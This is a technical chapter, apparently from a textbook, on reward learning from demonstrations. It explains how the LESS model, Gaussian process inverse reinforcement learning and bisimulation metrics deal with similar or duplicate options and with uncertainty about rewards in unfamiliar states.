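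A robot arm's paths form a continuum, so they can't be counted individually as buses can. How many lie close to a given path depends on the obstacles, the joint limits and how the designer samples the paths.

### Dividing by the density

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, change the model so that similar trajectories share their probability. Their model, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), divides each trajectory's weight by the density of trajectories around it:

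p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), ξ′) dξ′

The function s measures how similar ξ′ is to ξ. If nine trajectories have identical features and nothing else is near them, each gets a ninth of the weight and together they count as one option. For trajectories that are merely close, Bobu and colleagues use a radial kernel, which falls off with distance in feature space:

s(φ(ξ), ξ′) = (1/(σ√(2π))) × exp(-‖φ(ξ) - φ(ξ′)‖² / (2σ²))

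The bandwidth σ sets how close two trajectories must be to count as alike. Suppose four equally good routes are described by a single feature, which is 0 for a route on the left and 10, 11 and 12 for three on the right. The Boltzmann model gives the left route 25%. LESS does the same with σ = 0.1, because no route resembles any other. The left route gets 38% with σ = 1 and 48% with σ = 3. With σ = 100 it is back at 25%, because all four routes look alike and the densities cancel out. LESS therefore differs from the Boltzmann model only at intermediate bandwidths, where the choice of σ can nearly double a route's probability.

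Bobu and colleagues set the bandwidth σ automatically by sampling trajectories and choosing the value under which the kernel gives the sampled features the highest likelihood. As printed, their formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the best bandwidth would always be zero. Presumably their code leaves that term out, which is the usual remedy. Either way, the procedure depends only on where the sampled trajectories lie and uses no evidence about which ones people see as alike.

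### Left or right around an obstacle

Bobu and colleagues ran an online study to test whether people group similar routes. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a route from start to goal. A control group of 40 had a left route and a right route that mirrored each other, plus a longer route through the obstacle as an attention check. In this group, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, equal to the original right route in length, colour and number of turns.

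| | Share going left |
|---|---|
| Control group, one route on each side | 47.5% |
| Boltzmann prediction with three routes on the right | 23% |
| LESS prediction with three routes on the right | 47.5% |
| Observed with three routes on the right | 41% |

Counting the right-hand share three times gives the Boltzmann prediction of 0.475/(0.475 + 3 × 0.525) = 0.23. The observed share differed significantly from this prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

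The evidence is somewhat weaker than these tests suggest, because they treat the 47.5% as exact when it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for chance in both groups, the observed share is about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, which gives p ≈ 0.08. The result still favours LESS and fits what Debreu expected, but it supports the general idea of grouping more than the particular formula. The researchers assigned the left route a density of one and the right routes a density of three by hand, so the study did not test the kernel or the bandwidth.

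### How density distorts what the robot learns

The same counting affects inference. Suppose a robot's candidate routes include one to the left of an obstacle and nine nearly identical ones to the right. The robot assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person values going left 2 units more than going right and that they value it 2 units less.

If the person goes left once, a Boltzmann learner assigns that choice a 45% chance if the person prefers left and a 1.5% chance if the person prefers right, so it infers a preference for left with 97% probability. If the person instead takes one of the nine routes on the right, the chances of that route are 11% for someone who prefers right and 6% for someone who prefers left, so the learner infers a preference for right with only 64% probability. The learner gets a lot of information from a demonstration in a sparse region but little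 from one in a dense region, because under either hypothesis the person could easily have picked a near-copy instead. A LESS learner that counts the nine routes as one option infers the matching preference with 88% probability in both cases.

In this example, a Boltzmann learner needs six demonstrations on the right to outweigh one on the left. If the person goes left once and right five times, the Boltzmann learner still assigns 62% probability to a preference for left, while the LESS learner assigns more than 99.9% to a preference for right.

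Which learner is correct depends on how the person chooses. Someone who picks among ten separate routes without caring about sides would go right nine times out of ten, so going right only five times out of six is weak evidence that they prefer the left. If the person instead picks a side first and then a route, the Boltzmann learner's conclusion is badly wrong.

More data would not correct this error. Suppose the person is indifferent and picks a side by tossing a coin. A Boltzmann learner can fit a 50% share for the left only by assigning it a reward log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the right's. Each further demonstration reduces the uncertainty around this estimate. In a new room with one route on each side, a robot that maximised the learned reward would always go left, even if that route included a detour that lowered its reward by up to 2.2.

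Bobu and colleagues tested both possibilities in a simulation where a person teaches a robot whether to stay close to or far from two objects on a grid. Using eight true rewards, they generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from the Boltzmann model and 1,200 from LESS. For both kinds of demonstrations, inference put more probability on the true reward when it used the model that had generated them. The case for using LESS to learn rewards therefore depends on how well it describes people's behavior.

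In one of these sets, the Boltzmann learner was confident for a bad reason. Two trajectories passed fairly close to the bottom object and lay in a denser part of feature space, while the others stayed away from both objects and lay in a sparse part. The Boltzmann learner practically ignored the two in the denser part and became very confident that the person wanted to avoid both objects. The LESS learner divided its belief between that hypothesis and the hypothesis that only the top object mattered. The Boltzmann learner happened to be right, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it would have confidently inferred the wrong reward if the two closer trajectories had been the ones in the sparse region.

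### Carrying a mug past a laptop

Bobu and colleagues collected real demonstrations from 12 people, who physically guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from the person's own body. Such an arm has too many possible paths to sum over, so the robot uses a random sample, and a different sample changes the densities. The researchers drew ten samples at each of five sizes, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the ten resulting posteriors differed for the same demonstration.

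In the laptop task, the LESS posteriors differed significantly less than the Boltzmann posteriors for samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories, but not for samples of 300 and 1,000. The table task showed a similar trend. In the task about the person's body, the methods differed only at 1,000, and the researchers suspect that the demonstrations in that task were more ambiguous.

The result reversed when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations for a task. The Boltzmann posteriors were then more consistent, at least for the smallest samples, and both methods converged as the samples grew. The researchers also attribute this to density. A single demonstration may fall in a dense region under one sample and a sparse region under another, so the Boltzmann learner's conclusion varies in strength. Among 12 demonstrations, a few are likely to fall in sparse regions whatever the sample,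 and these dominate the posterior each time.

If that explanation is right, the consistency doesn't count in the learner's favor. The learner keeps reaching the same conclusion because it keeps relying on the same few people, who may be unusual. The measure can't show whether the learner is accurate, since it compares posteriors with one another and not with the truth. A learner that ignored the demonstrations altogether would get a perfect score. For the pooled result, Bobu and colleagues say they don't know whether LESS is less accurate or whether the Boltzmann model is preferable when there are enough varied demonstrations.

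### Which trajectories are alike?

LESS corrects the counting only if its features capture what people regard as similar. All four good routes in the online study had the same length. If length were the only feature, LESS would treat the left route as a duplicate of the other three and make the same prediction as the Boltzmann model. To group the routes by side, LESS needs a feature for their location, even if the person's reward depends on length alone. The designer therefore needs features that affect similarity as well as features that affect the reward.

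Bobu and colleagues name this reliance on pre-specified features as a limitation. In another simulation, the demonstrator's sense of similarity depended on each trajectory's average position, which the robot didn't record. LESS still inferred the reward better than the Boltzmann model, but perhaps only because a version of LESS generated the demonstrations. In the worst case, an unrecorded feature makes every option look different to the person, who then behaves much as the Boltzmann model predicts.

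Later work identifies the same problem but proposes different solutions. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) defends the Boltzmann model by proving that it is the only one that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and a few other conditions. This independence also lets a designer add or remove actions without changing the relative preferences among the rest. But Pitis advises against the model when options overlap. Given ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, it puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases. Pitis points to the nested logit model from economics, in which the chooser picks a group of similar options and then an option within it. That works if somebody can define the groups, which is easy for buses and trains but much harder for arm movements.

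Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, found a related problem in rewards learned from pairwise comparisons. When people disagree, the standard method ranks texts by their average win rate against all the others, so extra copies of one text help whichever texts tend to beat it. In a test with machine-written descriptions of Paris and simulated judges, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art. The remedy weights each text by the share of the space of possible texts that lies closer to it than to any other. Near-copies then split a weight between them, and in the test, adding them hardly changed the rewards. The designer still has to choose the distance measure and the boundaries of the space.

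*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) shows most clearly how much such choices matter. It concerns models that pick one option from a list. Adding five paraphrases of a wrong option to the list cut one model's accuracy from 88% to 56%. Like LESS, the proposed correction divides each option's weight by its summed similarity to the options on the list. It measures similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent the options, and ignores similarities below a threshold such as 0.5.

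| How the embeddings are centred | Similarity of paraphrases | Similarity of distinct options |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.984 | 0.796 |
| On the average of the options on offer | 0.193 | -0.287 |
| On the average of a large set of training options | 0.931 | 0.463 |

Without centring, even distinct options exceed the threshold and get penalised as duplicates. Centring on the average of the options on offer removes what the paraphrases have in common, because they make up most of that average, so they no longer look like duplicates. Only the last method separates the paraphrases from the distinct options. With this centring, the correction raised accuracy from 63% to 87% on a model that scores each option independently, when there were three paraphrases. All three rows use the same formula and differ only in the point from which the designer measures.

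Gul and colleagues, by contrast, argue that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser, not on the objects themselves. Two buses are duplicates for a traveller if swapping one for the other never changes how often the traveller picks anything else. To someone who cares about colour, a red bus and a yellow bus are different options. On this view, the learner should infer similarity from choices, which requires seeing the same person choose from different sets of options. Demonstrations in a single environment don't provide that.

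*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that comparisons between two options don't reveal how the values people place on them are correlated. The paper assumes that these values follow a joint normal distribution, in which similar options have correlated values. Suppose people split evenly between every two of three options. If the values are independent and equally variable, each option is the favourite of a third of the people, but if two options are near-duplicates, the third is the favourite of almost half. The pairwise data are the same in both cases. But if people choose the best of three, their choices identify all the correlations, apart from shifts and changes of scale that never affect a choice.

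A robot could collect such data by showing people three trajectories at a time. It would learn how similar those trajectories seem to the people choosing, but would still need a rule, such as a kernel, to estimate similarity for trajectories it hadn't shown.

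## A Gaussian process reward for driving near police cars

A kernel can also set how closely the rewards of individual states vary together, which is how Gaussian process reward learning uses it. Unlike the highway and taxi methods above, this approach doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

### Predicting one reward from another

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint normal distribution, so each reward has a bell-shaped distribution and each pair of rewards has a covariance. A mean function gives the expected reward of a state before any data arrive, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

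k(x, x′) = v × exp(-‖x - x′‖² / (2ℓ²))

Here v is the prior variance of each reward. The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two states can be before their rewards are only weakly correlated.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, and a robot knows that one state has a reward of -1. If that reward has correlation ρ with the reward of a new state, the rules for normal distributions predict -ρ for the new state, with a variance of 1 - ρ². At distance 2, the prediction depends entirely on the length scale:

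| Length scale | Correlation | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | -0.92 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.61 | -0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | about 0 | about 1 |

When several rewards are known, let u be the vector of those rewards, K the matrix of covariances among their states, and k\* the vector of covariances between those states and the new state x\*. With a prior mean of 0, the predicted reward is k\*ᵀK⁻¹u, and its variance is k(x\*, x\*) - k\*ᵀK⁻¹k\*. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, point out that the variance formula does not contain the observed values, which here are the rewards u. For a fixed kernel, the robot is therefore equally confident in its prediction whether the known rewards vary smoothly or erratically.

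The lawn robot's Bayesian learner was already using a Gaussian process, because a weighted sum of features with independent standard normal weights is a Gaussian process with kernel φ(x)·φ(x′). This kernel forced the rewards of turf and flower bed to add up to exactly -1. With a Gaussian kernel with v = ℓ = 1, their sum has a mean of -0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.76, which is a more reasonable belief.

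Kernels still restrict the hypothesis space. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) treats linear rewards as a special case of a kernel model. The kernel method replaces the linear assumption that the features can express the true reward with the assumption that the true reward belongs to the set of functions the kernel generates.

### Why speed and police need more than a sum

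*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) introduced a method called GPIRL and tested it on a simulated three-lane highway. The driver wants to go as fast as possible, but never more than twice the speed of traffic when a police vehicle is within two car lengths.

Suppose driving fast has a reward of 1 on an open road and -1 near the police, while driving slowly has a reward of 0 anywhere. A linear reward with one feature for "fast" and one for "police nearby" needs weights of 1 and 0 to match the open-road and slow-driving values, which gives speeding past the police a reward of 1. Changing the police weight to -2 corrects that, but it also gives driving slowly near the police a reward of -2, so the car would avoid police cars altogether when it only needed to slow down.

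Adding a third feature, for being both fast and near the police, solves the problem with weights of 1, 0 and -2. This is why Levine and colleagues expect linear methods such as maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are already known. They chose experiments that would be hard for linear methods, and argue that in practice it is often difficult to ensure the features are good enough.

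### How GPIRL learns the kernel and the rewards together

GPIRL's kernel has a separate relevance weight λⱼ for each feature:

k(x, x′) = β × exp(-½ Σ λⱼ(xⱼ - x′ⱼ)²)

The constant β is the prior variance. The weight λⱼ equals 1/ℓⱼ², so a large weight means a short length scale for that feature. Two states get similar rewards if they have similar values on every feature with a large weight, however much they differ on the others.

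In ordinary Gaussian process regression, the learner sees some of the function's values. GPIRL sees only the driver's actions, so it has to infer the rewards too:

1. Choose a set of states, called inducing points, whose rewards u the method will represent explicitly. Levine and colleagues use all the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. Inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of their number, so on large problems they use far fewer inducing points than there are states.
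2. Guess u, β and the relevance weights, and use the posterior mean to fill in the rewards r of all other states.
3. Score the guess, using the maximum-entropy model for the probability of the demonstrations D.
4. Adjust u, β and the weights to raise the score, and repeat from step 2 until it stops rising.

Apart from a constant, the score is

log P(D | r) - ½uᵀK⁻¹u - ½ log|K| - ½ tr(K⁻²) - Σ log(λⱼ + 1)

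The first term rewards agreement with the driver's actions. The second penalises large rewards, and especially large differences in reward between states that are similar under the kernel. The third favours kernels that make states more alike, because the determinant |K| shrinks as the rewards become more correlated. Without the fourth term, the third could push the score to infinity by shrinking all the relevance weights to zero. The last term favours kernels with few relevant features.

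GPIRL also treats the positions of the inducing points as slightly uncertain, which multiplies the covariance between any two different points by exp(-σ² Σ λⱼ), with σ² = 0.005. This stops two points from becoming exact duplicates if at least one feature is relevant.

For a new road, GPIRL keeps u and the kernel and uses the posterior mean as the reward. It discards the variance.

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, make a different assumption about similarity by giving each action its own Gaussian process, uncorrelated with the others. Under that prior, the reward for braking in a state is unrelated to the reward for accelerating there until the demonstrations link them.

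### Coloured objects and police cars

Levine and colleagues' first test, objectworld, is a 32-by-32 grid with randomly placed objects, each with an inner and an outer colour. A cell's reward is positive if it is within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of one with outer colour 2, negative if only the first condition holds, and zero otherwise. The features measure the distance to the nearest object of each colour. Inner colours and any other outer colours don't affect the reward.

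The researchers scored each method by how much value its policy lost under the true reward, both in the training world and in four new random worlds. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward. GPIRL still did well with 12 colours. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse, even when it was set to prefer using few features, because no weighted sum of the features can express this reward.

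The highway features were the distances to the nearest police vehicle, civilian vehicle, car and motorcycle in various lanes, and the driver's speed and lane. One version used continuous features, and the other used yes-or-no features for whether each distance was below some threshold. With the yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only modestly better than older methods on the training roads but much better on new ones. The older methods had found rewards that produced reasonable driving on the training roads without capturing the rule about police. With continuous features, the linear methods struggled even on the training roads. GPIRL also came closest to the intended policy when humans gave the demonstrations.

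A copy of the driver's behaviour would do well on the training road, so the results on new roads are better evidence that GPIRL found the right features. But the new worlds came from the same random generator as the training worlds. The irrelevant colours varied during training and remained irrelevant afterwards. The tests therefore show that GPIRL can ignore an irrelevant feature, but not what happens when a feature only appeared irrelevant because the demonstrations never included a situation where it mattered.

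### How the variance vanishes

Suppose two states agree on every feature except feature j, on which they differ by d. Under GPIRL's kernel, the correlation between their rewards is

ρ = exp(-½λⱼd² - σ² Σ λᵢ)

If the reward of the first state is known, the variance at the second is

β(1 - ρ²) = β(1 - exp(-λⱼd² - 2σ² Σ λᵢ))

As λⱼ falls to zero, the term with d disappears, however large d is. Since 2σ² = 0.01, the remaining variance is β(1 - exp(-0.01 Σ λᵢ)). If the other weights add up to 1, this is about 1% of the prior variance, so the standard deviation is about 10% of its prior value. Knowing the rewards of more states can only lower it further.

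Suppose the car also records the amount of ice on the road, which was 0 in every demonstration. GPIRL has inferred a reward of 1 for driving fast on an open, dry road, and β is 1. The car then reaches an open road with an ice reading of 3.

| Relevance weight on ice | Predicted reward for driving fast on ice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A true reward of -2 lies two standard deviations from the prior mean, which is unusual but quite possible. When the weight on ice is 0, that reward lies 30 standard deviations from the prediction, and an ice reading of 300 would not change the prediction or its confidence.

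The demonstrations contain no evidence for a weight of 0. All the training states have the same ice reading, so the weight λⱼ multiplies a difference of zero for every pair and affects the score only through the penalties and the small allowance for uncertain positions. The penalty on relevant features and the determinant term both favour a weight of 0. The term that prevents duplicates can favour a larger weight, but for reasons unrelated to ice. A weight of 0 can therefore mean either that the driver saw ice and didn't care, or that the demonstrations included no ice.

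A Bayesian learner with a linear reward would do better here. If the weight on ice has a standard normal prior and ice never varies, the posterior for that weight equals the prior. The predicted reward at an ice reading of 3 then has a standard deviation of at least 3. GPIRL loses this uncertainty because it keeps only the best-scoring set of relevance weights.

### Fitted length scales are often too long

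Less extreme versions of the problem are common in Gaussian process regression, where the usual method picks the length scales that make the observed values most probable. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that with little data, both short and long length scales may fit well. The best-fitting one can then be too long, which makes the model overconfident. They propose finding a range that contains the true length scales with 95% probability and computing the variance from the shortest length scales in that range.

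They tested this on ordinary prediction tasks by counting how often the true value fell more than about 1.4 standard deviations from the prediction. If the model is correct and the measurements are noise-free, this should happen about 16% of the time.

| Data | Training points | Best-fitting length scales | Averaged over plausible length scales | Short end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
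| House prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | – | 1% |

More data didn't always help. On house prices every method got worse, and on the robot arm the standard method was still almost always wrong with 10,000 points. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) describes a proof by Hadji and Szabó that, for a large class of true functions, a model with a Gaussian kernel and a fitted length scale can have a credible region whose probability of containing the truth falls to zero as data accumulate.

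The fitting procedure also doesn't show when the kernel itself is unsuitable. *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Gaussian kernel, which assumes a very smooth function, applied to a function that isn't smooth. Maximum likelihood finds the best length scale for that kernel, but doesn't show that another kernel would be better. The police rule isn't smooth either, because the reward drops abruptly at two car lengths. For continuous features, Levine and colleagues therefore used a kernel that stretches part of each feature's range, so that the reward can change quickly there and slowly elsewhere.

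A length scale that is too short is safer for the variance than one that is too long. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) proves that, for a Gaussian kernel with a single length scale, the error bounds remain valid if the length scale is too short. But GPIRL uses only the mean, and a short length scale causes a different problem for learners that do this.

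### Unfamiliar states return to zero

Far from all known states, the correlations fall to zero and the predicted reward returns to the prior mean, which is 0 in GPIRL. If all the known rewards are negative, an unfamiliar state then gets a higher predicted reward than any known state.

Suppose a delivery robot has learned that every square of an ordinary street has a reward of -1, and its task ends when it arrives. A direct route of six squares has a total reward of -6. A detour through 20 squares unlike anything in the demonstrations has a predicted total of about 0, so a robot that uses only the mean takes the detour. The prediction for each unfamiliar square has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this robot ignores the standard deviation. The shorter the length scale, the more squares count as unfamiliar.

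The problem is smaller in tasks that never end. Adding the same constant to every reward in such a task doesn't change the driver's behaviour, so the prior, not the demonstrations, sets the overall level of the rewards. Because the prior pulls rewards towards 0, some usually come out positive and others negative. An unfamiliar state therefore gets a roughly average reward, which is still far too high if the state is dangerous.

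A designer can choose a lower prior mean. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses -1 in its simulated driving and moon-landing tasks. With that mean, the detour would be worth -20, and the robot would take the direct route. But the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. In the landing task, the prior standard deviation is 50 and a crash reduces the reward by 100, so a mean of -1 hardly differs from 0.

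### Can a cautious policy use the variance?

Levine and colleagues suggest two uses for the variance that GPIRL discards. The learner could follow a "conservative" policy that avoids states with uncertain rewards, or it could ask the expert for demonstrations in those states.

A conservative policy would keep the delivery robot out of the unfamiliar squares, where the variance is large, but it would not keep the car off the ice. Suppose the car chooses between the icy road and a dry road whose traffic is somewhat new to it, with a correlation of 0.92 to the known state. The predicted rewards are 0.995 for the icy road and 0.92 for the dry one, a difference of 0.07. If a cautious planner subtracts two standard deviations, the rewards fall to about 0.80 and 0.15, and the icy road's lead grows to 0.64. This happens because the kernel produces uncertainty about the traffic but almost none about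 the ice.

GPIRL's variance formula also treats the rewards at the inducing points as known exactly, although the method only infers them from behaviour. Some of these points are random states that no demonstrator visited, and the formula gives even these a variance of zero. A cautious policy would therefore also need a distribution over the rewards at the inducing points.

Bajgar and colleagues' method, QVIRL, keeps that uncertainty. It learns a distribution over the long-run values of actions and derives a distribution over rewards from it. They tested it on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each, so at least 39 of the 64 states had no demonstrated action. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, while those of an earlier fast method contained it 52% of the time. They then had QVIRL plan for the average return in the worst tenth of plausible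 cases. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100, this raised the worst-tenth score only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9.

These grids were also a favourable test because the researchers drew each state's reward independently from the same distribution that QVIRL used as its prior, so there was no similarity between states to get wrong. In the driving and landing tasks, where QVIRL uses a kernel with one length scale per feature, they measured returns and how well QVIRL predicted the expert's actions, but not whether its intervals contained the true rewards.

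QVIRL sets each feature's starting length scale to the feature's typical change from one step of a demonstration to the next. This is cautious because a feature that hardly varied gets a very short length scale, so a new value counts as far from the demonstrated ones. A feature that never varied would need special treatment, because the method divides each feature by its standard deviation, which would be zero. Training then adjusts the length scales, and the published tests don't show whether they stay cautious.

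Asking for demonstrations can work well when the kernel is suitable. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to represent unknown constraints, such as obstacles around a seven-joint robot arm. The method uses the posterior to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration, and it recovered the constraints more accurately than random selection did. But choosing queries by variance would never produce one about the ice.

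Capone and colleagues' remedy would help with ice if the car records it. If ice never varied in the demonstrations, the data do not rule out any length scale for it, so the short end of the range stays short and the reward on an icy road keeps a large variance. If ice varied and the driver ignored it, short length scales become implausible and the variance falls. The remedy can therefore distinguish the two meanings of a zero weight. However, the car would also hesitate over harmless novelties, such as a new colour of road marking, until somebody demonstrated that they don't matter.

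### Learning the kernel's inputs

Relevance weights can rescale features but cannot combine them. In a test called binary world, every cell of a grid is red or blue, and a state's nine features are the colours of the cells in the surrounding 3-by-3 block. The reward is +1 if exactly four cells are blue, -1 if five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one cell can therefore change the reward from +1 to -1, and two blocks that differ in eight cells can both be worth +1. All nine cells matter equally, so no choice of relevance weights makes blocks with the same number of blue cells alike.

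*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) adds a second Gaussian process in front of the first. The added process converts the recorded features into new ones, and the reward depends on distances between those. The method learns both layers together from the demonstrations. In binary world, states with the same reward were mixed together in the original features but formed separate clusters in the learned ones. GPIRL and the deep version both performed satisfactorily in the training world, but the deep version did much better in new worlds. The deep version also had the lowest probability of speeding near police in a similar highway test.

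Jin and colleagues train the first layer with a distribution over its values, but they use single best estimates to predict rewards in new states because the full calculation requires too much computation. As in GPIRL, the planner receives a reward without a variance.

Even when the variance is used, a learned kernel can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies Gaussian processes whose inputs come from a neural network. The training objective contains the same determinant term as GPIRL's score, so it improves when the network moves inputs closer together. The network can then map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, and the Gaussian process gives them low variance. This failure is called feature collapse.

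The researchers trained classifiers on photographs of animals and vehicles and measured how often each one was more uncertain about an image of a house number than about a familiar kind of photograph. One existing method scored 49.8%, about the 50% expected by chance, and another scored 87.6%, although both classified over 93% of the familiar images correctly. Both scored about 96% after the researchers required distances between learned features to stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs. They also changed the type of network, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

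In binary world, that constraint would remove much of the benefit of learning features. A good feature there puts two blocks that differ in eight dots close together and two that differ in one dot far apart, and the constraint discourages both. To keep unfamiliar inputs apart, the designer has to trust the original distances to some extent.

For raw images, Bajgar and colleagues designed the kernel by hand. In the video game Pong, 45% of its weight goes to comparing small patches at the same positions on two screens, 45% to comparing how those patches have just changed, and the rest to overall layout and individual pixels. They chose different settings for Space Invaders and kept them fixed during training. QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong, close to the 20.0 of a leading imitation method, and 701 in Space Invaders, where the imitation method scored 740. Because the Pong kernel compares only how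 screens look and how they have just changed, it treats two screens as nearly identical when the ball is barely within reach of the paddle on one and barely out of reach on the other, although the first leads to a return and the second to a lost point.

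## Comparing states by what follows from them

A distance between states can separate those two Pong screens if it compares what happens next instead of how the screens look. In *Learning from Demonstration Using MDP Induced Metrics*, Melo and Lopes (2010) generalised demonstrations with a kernel-based method that uses a distance derived from the decision process. The best-known distance of this kind is the bisimulation metric, under which two states are close if their immediate rewards are close and they lead to states that are also close.

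### The bisimulation metric

Bisimulation began in computer science as a test of whether two processes behave identically. In an MDP, two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012, first published in 2004) argues that this definition is too strict. The probabilities in a model are usually estimates, and a tiny change in one of them can make two bisimilar states no longer bisimilar.

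Suppose states s and t both have a reward of 0. From s, the process moves to u or v with probability 0.5 each. From t, it moves to u with probability 0.6 and to v with probability 0.4. It then stays in that state forever, with a reward of 0 per step in u and 1 in v. s and t are nearly the same, but they are not bisimilar.

Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. With all rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it satisfies

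d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c_R × |r(s, a) - r(s′, a)| + c_T × W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ]

Here P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s. The constants c_R and c_T weight rewards and transitions, and sum to at most 1. A natural choice is c_R = 1 - γ and c_T = γ.

W is the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, W is the least work needed to rearrange one pile into the other, where the work of moving some sand is its amount times the distance it travels. The distance between two states is d itself, so the definition of d is circular. One can compute d by starting with d = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

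With γ = 0.9, the distance between u and v is 0.1 after one round, 0.19 after two and 0.271 after three, and it approaches 1. Turning the next-state distribution of s into that of t means moving 0.1 of the probability from v to u. The distance between u and v is 1 in the limit, so W = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

What makes this distance attractive is a bound on values. If γ is at most c_T, the optimal values of any two states satisfy

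|V\*(s) - V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′) / c_R

In the example, s is worth 4.5 and t is worth 3.6. The difference of 0.9 equals the bound, 0.09/0.1, so the bound can't be improved in general.

The distance is slow to compute. At γ = 0.9 it takes 44 rounds to get within 0.01 of the answer, and each round requires solving an optimal transport problem for every action and every pair of states. The total work grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states makes the computation take more than 16 times as long. Ferns and colleagues also tried a faster version that only compares the probabilities of reaching each group of bisimilar states. It ran 100 to 10,000 times faster on a 25-cell grid. But with little discounting, it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as they raised the distance at which two states could merge.

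According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024), most people use these metrics to merge nearby states. The guarantee on the resulting error in value is weak. If every state in a cluster is within ε of a central state, the simplest bound on that error is 2ε/(c_R(1 - γ)), or 200ε at γ = 0.9. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 10, which is the full range of possible values. Actual errors on the grid were much smaller.

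All of these results concern, in the words of Ferns and colleagues, "a fixed, known MDP", and the reward is part of the MDP.

### Copying actions to similar states

The argument behind the value bound also applies to single actions. If two states are ε apart, the long-run value of any action differs between them by at most ε/c_R. A learner that copies the best action from one state to the other, and then behaves optimally, therefore loses at most 2ε/c_R in long-run value. This is a good reason to use such a distance when imitating people.

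Melo and Lopes treat learning from demonstration as classification, with states as inputs and actions as labels. They assume that the demonstrated policy is optimal for some MDP, and they use a metric on the MDP's states to decide how a demonstration in one state should affect the prediction in another. In a simple classifier of this type, each demonstration counts as a vote for the action the person took, with less weight the further its state is from the one being classified. The output is a policy, so the method doesn't need to specify a reward.

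Melo and Lopes report that their method generalised about as well as IRL-based methods, with much less online computation, and better than supervised learning methods that ignore the structure of the MDP. The advantage over supervised learning makes sense because an ordinary classifier can compare states only by their raw descriptions, and states with similar descriptions may require different actions.

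The word "online" matters because the classifier needs a table of distances computed in advance. Once the table exists, the classifier only has to look distances up, whereas Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm solves a new planning problem in every round. Computing the table is easiest to justify if it can be used for many demonstrators, and demonstrators who want different things can share a table only if it doesn't depend on what any of them wants.

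A policy is also less reusable than a reward. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list as an advantage of IRL that the learner can account for differences between itself and the demonstrator. If a robot's wheels or the layout of the garden change, the robot can plan again using a reward, but with only a classifier it can only repeat the old actions.

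### Two garden gates

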